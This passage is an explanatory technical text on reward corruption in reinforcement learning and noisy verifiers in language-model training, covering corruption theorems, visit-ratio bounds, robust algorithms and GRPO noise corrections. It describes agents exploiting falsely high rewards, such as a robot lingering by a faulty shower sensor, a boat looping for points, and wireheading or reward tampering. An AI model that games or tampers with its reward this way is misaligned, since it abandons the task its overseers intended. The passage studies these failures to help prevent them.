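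Theorem 16 applies to such an agent too, because the available evidence may not be enough for an accurate model. The agent in the theorem starts with a prior probability for every environment in the class, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected true reward.

Suppose the agent has tried all six states in the example. It now gives a probability of 90 percent to the environment where no state is corrupt, and almost all of the remaining 10 percent to the one where states 1 and 6 are corrupt. The expected true reward of state 6 is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.92, compared with about 0.83 for state 5 and 0.25 for state 1. The agent therefore goes to state 6.

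In state 6 the agent observes a reward of 1 again. It would observe this reward in either environment, so the probabilities remain at 90 and 10 percent even after a million visits. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, the agent earns a true reward of 1/6 per step forever, just like the agent that maximises observed reward.

Making the agent more suspicious of high rewards doesn't improve the worst case. If it assigned more than 20 percent probability to states 1 and 6 being corrupt, it would settle on state 5. But the class also contains an environment with the same observed rewards where states 1 and 5 are corrupt and state 5 has a true reward of 1/6. If the agent were so suspicious that it settled on state 1, it would lose 5/6 per step in the environment where no state is corrupt. Wherever it settles, some environment in the class fits everything it has observed and gives that state the lowest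 possible true reward.

Everitt and colleagues attribute this failure to what they call self-observation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Every reading the robot takes of the shower's reward comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. Readings from the kitchen are only about the kitchen's reward, so they can't contradict the reading from the shower. Knowing that at most two states are corrupt doesn't help the robot much, because it can't tell which ones they are.

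A supervised learner often has an advantage because correct labels on similar photographs can outweigh a wrong one. An agent could have a similar advantage if it received feedback about states it was not in, such as feedback about the shower while it stood in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues prove that enough feedback of this kind reveals the true reward.

### How far the results reach

Both theorems concern the worst-case environment in a class, and an agent may do much better on average. If the agent in the example correctly assigns a 10 percent probability to states 1 and 6 being corrupted, its expected regret in state 6 is only 0.1 × 5/6, or about 0.08 per step, which is the lowest any policy could achieve with the same information.

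The worst case still matters in practice because falsely high rewards can attract the agent to corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues note that in the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, and that this would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore doesn't need an adversary to lead it to the states where its reward is most inflated.

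For the agent that treats reward as evidence, the theorem also requires a prior under which, in at least some environment, one state looks strictly better than all the others once the agent has tried them all. Almost every prior meets this condition, except extremely even ones under which no state ever stands out. An agent with such an even prior might as well choose at random, which would improve its worst case. In the six-state class, choosing a state at random earns at least 7/12 per step on average, because good states are common in every environment. Its regret is therefore at most 5/12, half that of the agents that pick the best-looking state. Everitt and colleagues build on the same idea in quantilisation, which chooses at random among only the high-scoring options.

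The theorem shows that these agents fail on some classes with two corrupt states, but they may succeed on others. In the construction, knowing the true reward of one state gives almost no information about the true reward of another. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, looked for classes where it gives more. They were encouraged by neural networks that learn well from noisy labels. Supervised learning can be seen as a special case of reinforcement learning, where the action is to choose a label and the reward is 1 if it matches the given label.

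They assumed that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, and that corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. Suppose the six states lie in a row, each 1/6 from the next. The environment where states 1 and 6 are corrupt is then impossible, because its true reward would fall from 5/6 to 1/6 between neighbouring states. The observed rewards rise smoothly along the row, so the agent can rely on them.

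Mancuso and colleagues' algorithm measures how much each state's observed reward violates the distance rule and marks the worst states as corrupt until no violations remain. They tested it on a grid where the true reward rises towards a goal in one corner and two other corners show a reward of 11 instead of 6. A standard learning algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and ended with an average true reward of 48. With the detection step it reached 64, the same as when it learned from the true rewards, although it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. On a grid with two more corrupt tiles on the way to the goal, it again reached 64 and took about twice as long. But the designer has to supply a suitable measure of distance, and the algorithm would miss a false reward that was similar to the rewards of neighbouring states.

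The negative results also depend on corruption that persists. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) instead models the observed reward as arbitrary with a fixed probability at each step. If this probability were 10 percent and the shower's true reward were always 0, about nine in ten readings there would be correct, and the robot could take their median to recover the true reward.

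When true rewards vary from visit to visit, some uncertainty remains. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves this with two environments that a learner can't tell apart, as in the mirror-image argument. Each has only one state and one action, so the learner may misjudge the state's value but can't choose a worse action. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses the same kind of model and adds a fixed probability that the agent observes an arbitrary next state. Everitt and colleagues had left open what happens when an agent's information about its own state is corrupt.

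They also left open the case where the agent's actions change the corruption function, as when it builds a delusion box around itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later treated this kind of interference separately. It covers only an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward, and leaves out cases like the boat race, where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the two problems need different remedies. A designer can correct a badly chosen reward by specifying a better one, but tampering calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. The two theorems apply to either kind of fault as long as the corruption function stays fixed.

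In the proof of Theorem 16, the agent also tries every state, which is feasible only if there are few states. A robot in a large house might never discover what the shower does to its sensor, in which case the fault would cause no loss. The loss is therefore less certain in large environments, but Everitt and colleagues expect agents to get better at exploiting corrupt rewards as they get better at maximising reward in general.

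An agent that cannot stay in one state can often get the same result by moving in a loop, as the boat did. If something pushed the robot out of the shower after every step, the robot might spend its time walking back to maximise its observed reward. The loss would shrink only if the robot did something useful while it was out of the shower.

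## How choosing actions turns a small average error into a large loss

Designers usually check a reward function by calculating its average error on a sample of states or answers. In the construction behind Theorem 16, this average can be tiny even though the agent loses nearly all the true reward it could have earned, because the agent visits states in different proportions from the designer's sample. A short derivation shows how much loss this difference can cause.

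### The visit-ratio bound

A policy's average true reward is the true reward of each state, weighted by how often the policy visits it. Its average observed reward uses the same weights. Suppose the agent ends up with the policy that has the highest average observed reward, called the learned policy here. Its regret per step is the best policy's true reward minus its own, which we can split into three parts:

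regret = (best policy's true reward − best policy's observed reward)

+ (best policy's observed reward − learned policy's observed reward)

+ (learned policy's observed reward − learned policy's true reward)

The middle part is never positive, because no policy has a higher observed reward than the learned one. The other two parts are reward errors, averaged over one policy's visits. If a state's error is the size of the gap between its observed and true reward, then

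regret ≤ average error over the best policy's visits + average error over the learned policy's visits

The designer usually knows neither average, only the average error over the states she sampled. But if a policy visits no state more than k times as often as her sample does, its average error is at most k times hers. So

regret ≤ (k for the best policy + k for the learned policy) × average error in the sample

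A supervised learner's action is to choose a label, and k is 1 because every classifier is given the same photographs. If a share η of the labels is wrong, both averages are at most η, so the bound is 2η, the same as for labels that an adversary chooses.

For a reinforcement learner, k can be as large as the number of states. Suppose an agent can go to any of 1,000 states and stay there. One state has a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. The observed rewards of the other states are correct, and the highest is 0.999. A designer who samples the states evenly finds an average error of 0.001. The agent goes to the corrupt state and stays, so it visits that state 1,000 times as often as the designer did, and its average error is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The best policy stays in an uncorrupted state and adds no error, so the bound is 1 per step, and the actual regret is 0.999.

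The bound gives the largest possible loss, and many errors cause a smaller one. If the corrupt state had shown 0.99 instead of 1, the average error would have been almost the same, but the agent would have chosen the honest state and lost nothing. An error that raises the rewards of all options equally is also harmless. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this case for reward models in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, where part of a score may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Fitting the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt removes that part, whereas fitting the scores themselves can leave it in as an error. However, fitting differences can make the estimates more variable in linear models, so it is not always the better choice.

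### When a low average error is enough

If every state has a probability of at least m in the designer's sample, no policy can have a k above 1/m. The regret is then at most 2/m times the average error, so a low enough error guarantees a low regret. With 1,000 evenly sampled states, an average error below 0.00005 keeps the regret under 0.1 per step.

A designer who first decides on an acceptable error, say 0.001, has no such guarantee. Some states may together make up less than 0.1 percent of her sample, and the reward there can be completely wrong without exceeding her limit. This is usually the case with language models, because they can write so many different answers that any one is likely to be extremely rare in the sample.

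Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound for that setting. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of answers from earlier models, then train a new policy to score well on it. The new policy writes different answers, on which the reward model may be less accurate. Tang and He's team prove that, for any given policy,

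gap between average observed and true reward ≤ coverage coefficient × root-mean-square error in the training data

The coverage coefficient is the root mean square of the visit ratios over the training data. In the example with 1,000 states, the coefficient is √1,000 and the root-mean-square error is √0.001, so the bound is again exactly 1. The bound applies only if the new policy never writes an answer that had zero probability in the training data. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers typically can't measure the error, because people's comparisons of answers do not reveal the true reward.

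The coefficient has one factor for prompts and one for answers. If the prompts come from the same distribution as before, as the training questions do in RLVR, the prompt factor is 1 and any amplification comes from the answers.

The learned policy's coefficient is hard to know in advance because it depends on which errors the policy learns to exploit. Lee and colleagues therefore also define a coefficient that covers every answer that some candidate reward function would rank first. If the original model writes one of these answers with probability 1 in 1,000, the coefficient for that prompt is at least 1,000. This coefficient can be far larger than the one for the best policy, so the learned reward function may still have large errors on bad answers even when the data cover good answers well.

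Best-of-N sampling, a simple selection method, can come close to this ceiling. A model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so the root mean square of the visit ratios is at most √N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the regret is at least about 0.17 × √N × the reward model's error. In that case, drawing 100 times as many answers multiplies the minimum regret by ten, although the reward model is no less accurate on average.

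### Errors that a second check does not catch

A visit ratio far below 1,000 can also cause serious harm. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, 10 good and 990 bad. The answer key marks all the good answers as good, but it also marks 1 percent of the bad ones, about 10 answers, as good. The wrongly marked answers were chosen at random, and the marks never change.

The marks are 99 percent accurate, so a supervised learner that copied them would misjudge about 1 percent of answers drawn at random from the 1,000. An agent that chooses among the 20 or so accepted answers is right only about half the time, because half of them are bad. It picks each accepted answer about 50 times as often as a random draw would, so its loss is about 50 × 0.01, or 0.5.

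The agent does worse when good answers are rarer. With one good answer and 999 bad ones, the key is still 99 percent accurate, but it accepts about 11 answers, and the agent is right about 9 percent of the time.

If a verifier replaces the fixed key and accepts any bad answer with a probability of 1 percent, independently on each check, the agent can submit each answer twice and keep the ones that pass both times. A bad answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing twice, so on average 0.1 of the 990 bad answers remain, along with all 10 good ones. The agent is then right about 99 percent of the time. With the fixed key, a second check returns the same marks, so the agent is still right only half the time.

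### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest score also makes that score a poor forecast of the option's true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

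An analyst estimates the value of three projects that are all worth exactly 0. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such projects, it is about 3.2. Each estimate is unbiased before the choice, but the highest one is likely to have a large positive error.

The analyst can be disappointed without having any regret, because these projects are all worth 0 and choosing one over another loses nothing. In a correction to some of their simulated figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more.

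Regret appears when the analyst chooses between an option with a reliable estimate and many uncertain ones. If a project known to be worth exactly 1 is added to three uncertain projects, at least one of the uncertain estimates exceeds 1 about 40 percent of the time, and the analyst then gives up the project worth 1 for one worth nothing. With 1,000 uncertain projects, this happens practically every time, because there are more estimates that could exceed 1, even though the errors are no larger.

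Q-learning, the algorithm in the grid simulation of Everitt and colleagues, makes this kind of choice at every update. It estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the highest estimate among the next available actions, usually discounted slightly for delay. If three next actions are worth 0 and their estimates have errors like the analyst's, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 too high on average. Later updates pass this excess on to the estimates for earlier states.

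If each reward has a new, independent error, an agent that keeps exploring can correct its mistakes. It tries the overrated action, receives a lower reward than it expected and reduces its estimate. In the shower example, the reward is wrong in the same way every time, so trying the action again only confirms the mistake. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records cannot try the action to check its estimate.

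### Corruption budgets

Some theorists have proved guarantees for reinforcement learners even against an adversary, by assuming a limit on the total corruption over time. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) divide learning into episodes of equal length. In C of them, an adversary may choose both the rewards and where the agent's actions lead. The agent doesn't know C or which episodes are corrupt. If the adversary corrupts the earliest episodes, it does lasting damage to standard algorithms, because they do most of their exploring then.

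Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues run several learners with different levels of tolerance to corruption. The more tolerant learners learn more slowly but correct the mistakes of the less tolerant ones. If C is the number of corrupted episodes, the regret is guaranteed to be at most roughly C + 1 times the regret without corruption, plus a term that grows with C².

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the multiplication with an addition. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the square. For T episodes and a finite set of states, their bound is

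regret ≤ about √T + C

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Here C is the total amount of corruption instead of a count of episodes. The algorithm does not need to know C, because it runs learners that each assume a different amount of corruption and compares their results. No algorithm can improve on the way this bound grows with C in the worst case.

If 1,000 of a million episodes are completely corrupt and each episode has a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, or 0.002 per episode, ignoring the omitted factors. The same calculation with the bound of Lykouris and colleagues gives about two million, which guarantees nothing because the agent can lose at most one million.

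As T grows, the additive bound on regret per episode approaches a multiple of C/T, the average corruption per episode. Similarly, a classifier's risk is at most twice the share of wrong labels. An agent that chooses its own actions can therefore be robust to an adversary who is active only some of the time.

But the bound is of little use when a state is always corrupt. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode by the largest discrepancy in any state, whether or not the agent visits it. If the shower's sensor is faulty in every episode, it can add 1 to C each time. C then equals T, and the bound of √T + T exceeds the most the agent could lose. In the example with 1,000 states, this can happen even though only 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt.

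Counting only the corruption that the agent encounters wouldn't make the bound useful, because an agent that stays in the shower encounters the faulty sensor in every episode, so that count also grows with T. The bound becomes useful if somebody repairs the sensor. If the repair comes after the first 1,000 of a million episodes, C stops at 1,000 and an algorithm of this kind can recover.

### Reinforcement learning from fixed data

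If small errors cause large losses because the agent is free to choose its actions, restricting that freedom should protect it. Offline reinforcement learning partly tests this idea. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, and cannot try any actions itself until training is over.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper had to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

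In one hopper dataset, the recorded robot stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a maximum of 1,000. Agents trained on the true rewards with an algorithm called ATAC stayed up for 808 steps, and those trained on the reversed rewards stayed up for 998. Agents trained on wrong rewards also often scored higher on the true reward than the recorded behaviour did, so they were not just copying it.

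Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms combined with favourable data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to actions whose consequences the data don't cover. In the hopper data, a recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings show a robot doing well. A pessimistic agent has to keep the robot upright to stay within the recorded situations, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues prove that such an agent will be close to optimal if it is pessimistic enough and the policies that look best among those staying within the data are also good by the true reward.

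When the data lacked this bias, wrong rewards made the agents perform worse. Episodes of the halfcheetah, a running robot, always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't depend on how well it runs. Li and Misra's team used a scale on which an expert scores about 100. On halfcheetah data from random actions, an algorithm called CQL scored 30.7 with the true rewards and −5.4 with the reversed ones. On a mixture of mediocre and expert data, it scored 75.2 and 42.4 respectively. Agents trained on more varied hopper data were also more sensitive to the rewards, because the data contained more ways to stay within the recorded situations. Varied data, which usually help in reinforcement learning, can therefore do harm if the reward is wrong.

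The true reward still had some influence on training. For most algorithms, the researchers chose settings separately for each dataset and kind of reward, by how well trial agents did on the true reward. They also edited the data with wrong rewards, deleting the moments when the hopper fell. That deletion does not explain the hopper result, since ATAC agents trained on the true rewards with the same moments deleted stayed up for only 840 steps.

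Fixed data alone would not help in the example with 1,000 states, because the protection depends on which states the records cover. If they cover all the states equally, they include the corrupt state with its reward of 1, and a pessimistic agent has no more reason to avoid that state than any other. Once training ends and the agent can choose its actions, it goes there and loses 0.999 per step. If the records leave the corrupt state out, pessimism keeps the agent away from it.

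### Supervised learners that change their own data

A supervised learner can lose its protection if its predictions influence the cases it receives. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts the fastest route. When many drivers follow the prediction, the route fills up and is no longer the fastest.

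In performative prediction, the distribution that examples come from depends on the model in use. A model that was optimal on the original data is therefore probably not optimal on the data that results from using it.

These works are mainly about changing data rather than wrong labels, but the visit-ratio bound also applies when both occur together. For example, the model that learned from the clerk to call small, fluffy dogs cats was wrong on 3 percent of the photographs. Suppose a pet insurer uses it to set prices, and cats are cheaper to insure. Some dog owners discover the mistake and have their dogs groomed to look fluffy. If small, fluffy dogs come to make up 30 percent of the photographs, the model is wrong ten times as often, although neither the model nor the clerk has changed.

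Retraining wouldn't solve the problem if the same clerk labels the new photographs. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the data that result from its own use. The insurer's model matches every label the clerk gives, so no other model can fit those labels better. It is therefore stable, even though it is wrong on 30 percent of the photographs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms will converge to stability however the model's use changes the data. When the labels are faulty, that convergence doesn't prevent this kind of error.

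The shift can also affect a learner that makes no choices, if it comes from outside the model. According to Lee and colleagues, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that ordinary regression can amplify errors when an adversary changes the distribution of the test data, and develops a regression method that avoids this.

Active learning is a milder case, because the learner chooses which examples the evaluator labels but not the ones it is tested on. It often selects the examples whose labels it is least able to predict. Suppose 5 percent of the photographs are blurred, and the clerk mislabels 40 percent of those but only 1 percent of the others. In a random sample, about 3 percent of the labels are wrong. If the learner selects only blurred photographs, 40 percent of the labels are wrong, so it needs many more of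 them to find the right rule. The 2η ceiling also no longer applies, because the training photographs differ from the ones in the test. But 95 percent of the test photographs are sharp, and the learner cannot make blurred ones more common.

The boundary that matters for the visit-ratio bound therefore doesn't coincide with the one between supervised and reinforcement learning:

| Learner | Chooses its training data | Influences the cases it meets in use |
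|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | No | No |
| Active learner | Yes | No |
| Insurer's classifier | Indirectly, if the insurer retrains it | Yes, through the pet owners |
| Offline agent | No | Yes |
| Agent that learns while acting | Yes | Yes |

The learners marked "yes" in the last column can raise their own visit ratios, although the insurer's classifier does so only because people respond to its mistakes.

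## Reward errors that a policy cannot exploit

An agent can turn a small average error into a large loss only if the error gives some answers a higher reward than better ones. Random errors don't favor any particular wrong answer, so a language model gains nothing by switching from one wrong answer to another. Some systematic errors are also hard to exploit, because the model can't choose which questions they occur on.

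### The same algebra as label noise

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, whatever the question or answer. A wrong answer, with a true reward of 0, then earns a on average, and a right answer, with a true reward of 1, earns 1 − b. One formula covers both:

expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward = a + J × true reward

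A policy's average true reward is its accuracy. With the error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 from the earlier example, a policy that is right half the time has an average observed reward of 0.45, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has 0.52. The more accurate policy has the higher average observed reward regardless of which answers they write. When both error rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p, and the formula becomes the noisy-risk identity for flipped labels, with accuracy in place of risk.

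Unequal error rates do less harm here than in the cat and dog example, where a classifier was penalized less for misclassifying a cat than for misclassifying a dog. A verifier's error rates depend on whether an answer is right, not on what the right answer is, so every mistake lowers a policy's expected reward by the same amount, J.

The formula assumes that errors are drawn anew each time an answer is graded. If the same errors recurred, a policy could learn to give wrong answers that were marked correct, as with the fixed answer key that was 99 percent accurate.

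### How GRPO responds to random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how random reward errors affect a model trained with GRPO. It tracks p, the share of the model's answers to a single question that are wrong.

The average reward for right answers is J higher than for wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = 1 − b − Jp is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The average advantage of right answers is therefore J/σ higher than that of wrong ones.

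The model's tendency to answer wrongly depends on an adjustable number z, through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each wrong answer moves z by its advantage times 1 − p, and each right answer moves it by its advantage times −p. Weighted by how often each occurs, these moves add up to −p(1 − p) × J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

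where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, which leaves three cases:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns to answer correctly.
- If J is zero, p does not change on average.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and training makes the model worse.

When J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". A verifier with false positive and false negative rates of 25% has a J of 0.5, and at p = 0.5 it halves the speed of learning.

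The slowdown gets worse as the model improves. With the same verifier, learning runs at about a third of the clean speed when 10 percent of the model's answers are wrong, and at about a ninth when only 1 percent are wrong. When so few answers are wrong, a perfect verifier would accept almost all of them, so σ would be small and GRPO would magnify the rare rejection. False rejections keep σ large, which weakens this effect. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if the verifier makes any false rejections, and in proportion to 1/t² if it makes none.

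The equation describes an average over many sampled answers with small learning steps, and it gives all wrong answers the same false positive rate. It also leaves p at 1 for a question the model never answers correctly, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and they then flipped verdicts at chosen rates, deciding separately for each program. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

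| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 percent |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 percent |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 percent |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16 percent |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. The near-total collapse at J = −0.1 is more surprising, because the equation predicts slow change when J is close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write answers that exceed the length limit and automatically score 0, which would push J down further.

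The experiment is weaker evidence about the accuracy that training eventually reaches. Accuracy in the noisy runs was still rising when they stopped, so the results are consistent with full recovery but don't demonstrate it.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, as the equation predicts for a model that is usually wrong. If every question were of average difficulty, J/σ would start at about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so learning would start more than twice as fast with false negatives. False positives reward many wrong answers along with the few right ones, while false negatives only withhold reward from some of the right ones. The equation also predicts that false negatives do more harm once the model is right more than half the time.

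### Experiments with flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for all answers to some questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an algorithm older than GRPO that compares answers with a learned estimate of their value instead of a group average. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, the model's accuracy started at about 5 percent. It peaked at 75.85 percent with clean rewards and at 72.02 percent with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, even though that much flipping reduced J to only 0.2.

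At 50 percent flips, training failed. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi read it as a failure to learn, which the theory predicts at J = 0. The flipped questions had little chance to recur, since 150 steps of at most 128 questions cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that recur many times.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared several patterns of random error at the same rate. They used MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, and rewarded a program by the share of tests it passed. They drew new errors at each visit to a problem. The table gives the best held-out reward when they flipped 10 percent of outcomes.

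| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test outcome separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group did less damage than the same number of scattered errors. Plesner and colleagues partly explain this by noting that flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. With a flip rate of p, the average update is therefore 1 − 2p times the clean one.

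Independent flips can also create differences in reward between equally correct answers. If a model gives eight correct answers, their advantages should all be zero, and they stay at zero if the whole group is flipped. If each verdict flips separately with a probability of 10 percent, at least one of the eight answers is rejected 57 percent of the time. If exactly one is rejected, it gets an advantage of about −2.65, and training discourages a correct answer.

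Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite. They expected that flipping the rewards of individual answers would slow training without much affecting the final result, so they flipped rewards for whole questions. The difference may come from the algorithm, since PPO does not normalise rewards within a group. Most of the comparisons by Plesner and colleagues also rest on only one or two runs.

When whole groups were flipped, Qwen3 8B tolerated higher flip rates. Late in training, its average reward was within 1 percentage point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20 percent. It was 2.0 points below the clean result at 30 percent and dropped substantially at 40 percent. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

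Losses were much larger in some other experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), depending strongly on the model. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in experiments by Lv and colleagues when 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. Damage can also spread beyond the training task. In work by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after it trained on noisy mathematics rewards.

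### Why the losses differ so much

Part of the difference is due to how long the models were trained. If noise slows learning, a run that stops early will end with lower accuracy even if a longer run would have caught up. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model had levelled off within 150 steps, so the noisy run had time to come close to the clean one. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, the runs at J = 0.3 had achieved less than half the improvement made with clean rewards when training stopped.

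Regularisation can make the loss permanent. Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Noise weakens only the reward's pull, so the model stays closer to the reference. In the equation above, suppose the reference model is wrong half the time and the penalty's weight is a tenth of the learning rate. The share of wrong answers then settles at about 7 percent with a perfect verifier, but at about 18 percent with one that rejects a quarter of correct answers and accepts a quarter of wrong ones.

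Neither Lv and colleagues nor Rad and colleagues used a KL penalty in these experiments. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used one, with a fixed number of passes through the data, but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so some of the reported drop in performance may come from the setup.

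The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain, because longer training might not prevent it and the theory predicts learning at J = 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reasoning ability, since this model did poorly even with clean rewards. Another possible reason is that the theory describes only average behaviour. A real run samples only a few answers per question, so random fluctuations may overwhelm a weak average signal.

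### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, we can correct for their effect on the average reward, as Natarajan and colleagues did for labels. Cai and colleagues credit Wang, Liu and Li with an earlier version of this correction for reinforcement learning. In 2020, Wang's team used the probability of each true reward turning into each observed one to derive a replacement reward for Q-learning agents, whose average equals the true reward.

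Cai and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a)/(1 − a − b)

If both error rates are 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 4/3 and a rejected one gets −1/3, the same values as in the corrected loss for labels. On average, the rewards again equal those of a perfect verifier. When J is small, the individual rewards become extreme. At error rates of 0.45, an accepted answer gets 5.5 and a rejected one gets −4.5, which makes training unstable.

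The forward correction avoids dividing by J = 1 − a − b, where a is the false positive rate, and needs only the false negative rate b. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by b and the update for a rejected one by b − 1. If b = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while wrong answers get −J. On average, training directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers, and right answers become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

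GRPO complicates both methods. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation undoes both changes, so applying the correction before normalisation has no effect. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections afterwards.

Random errors leave the direction of learning intact, so a correction can't do much to improve it. In the GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the average noisy update is exactly J times the clean one. Dividing by J is therefore equivalent to raising the learning rate, unless there is a KL penalty, in which case it also restores the balance between reward and penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* derives an exact correction for this variant and an approximate one for standard GRPO.

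All these corrections assume the same error rates for every question and answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often depend on content, in which case their formulas correct only an average. To estimate the false negative rate during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it accepts. In a test where the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

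### Wrong reference answers

An error in an answer key recurs every time the question is graded. If the key gives 12 where the right answer is 15, the verifier rejects every 15 and accepts every 12, so J is negative for that question and training favours the wrong answer.

Wrong answer keys are label noise inside reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't affect which questions the model gets. If a share η of the questions have wrong keys and the verifier makes no other mistakes, the average reward error is at most η under any policy. The visit-ratio bound therefore limits the loss on those questions to 2η, the same limit as for a classifier.

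A wrong answer key can also be harmless, while a wrong label usually isn't. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a reference answer affects RLVR only if the model can produce it. If the key gives 7,391 and the model never writes that number, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas a supervised learner would still train on 7,391.

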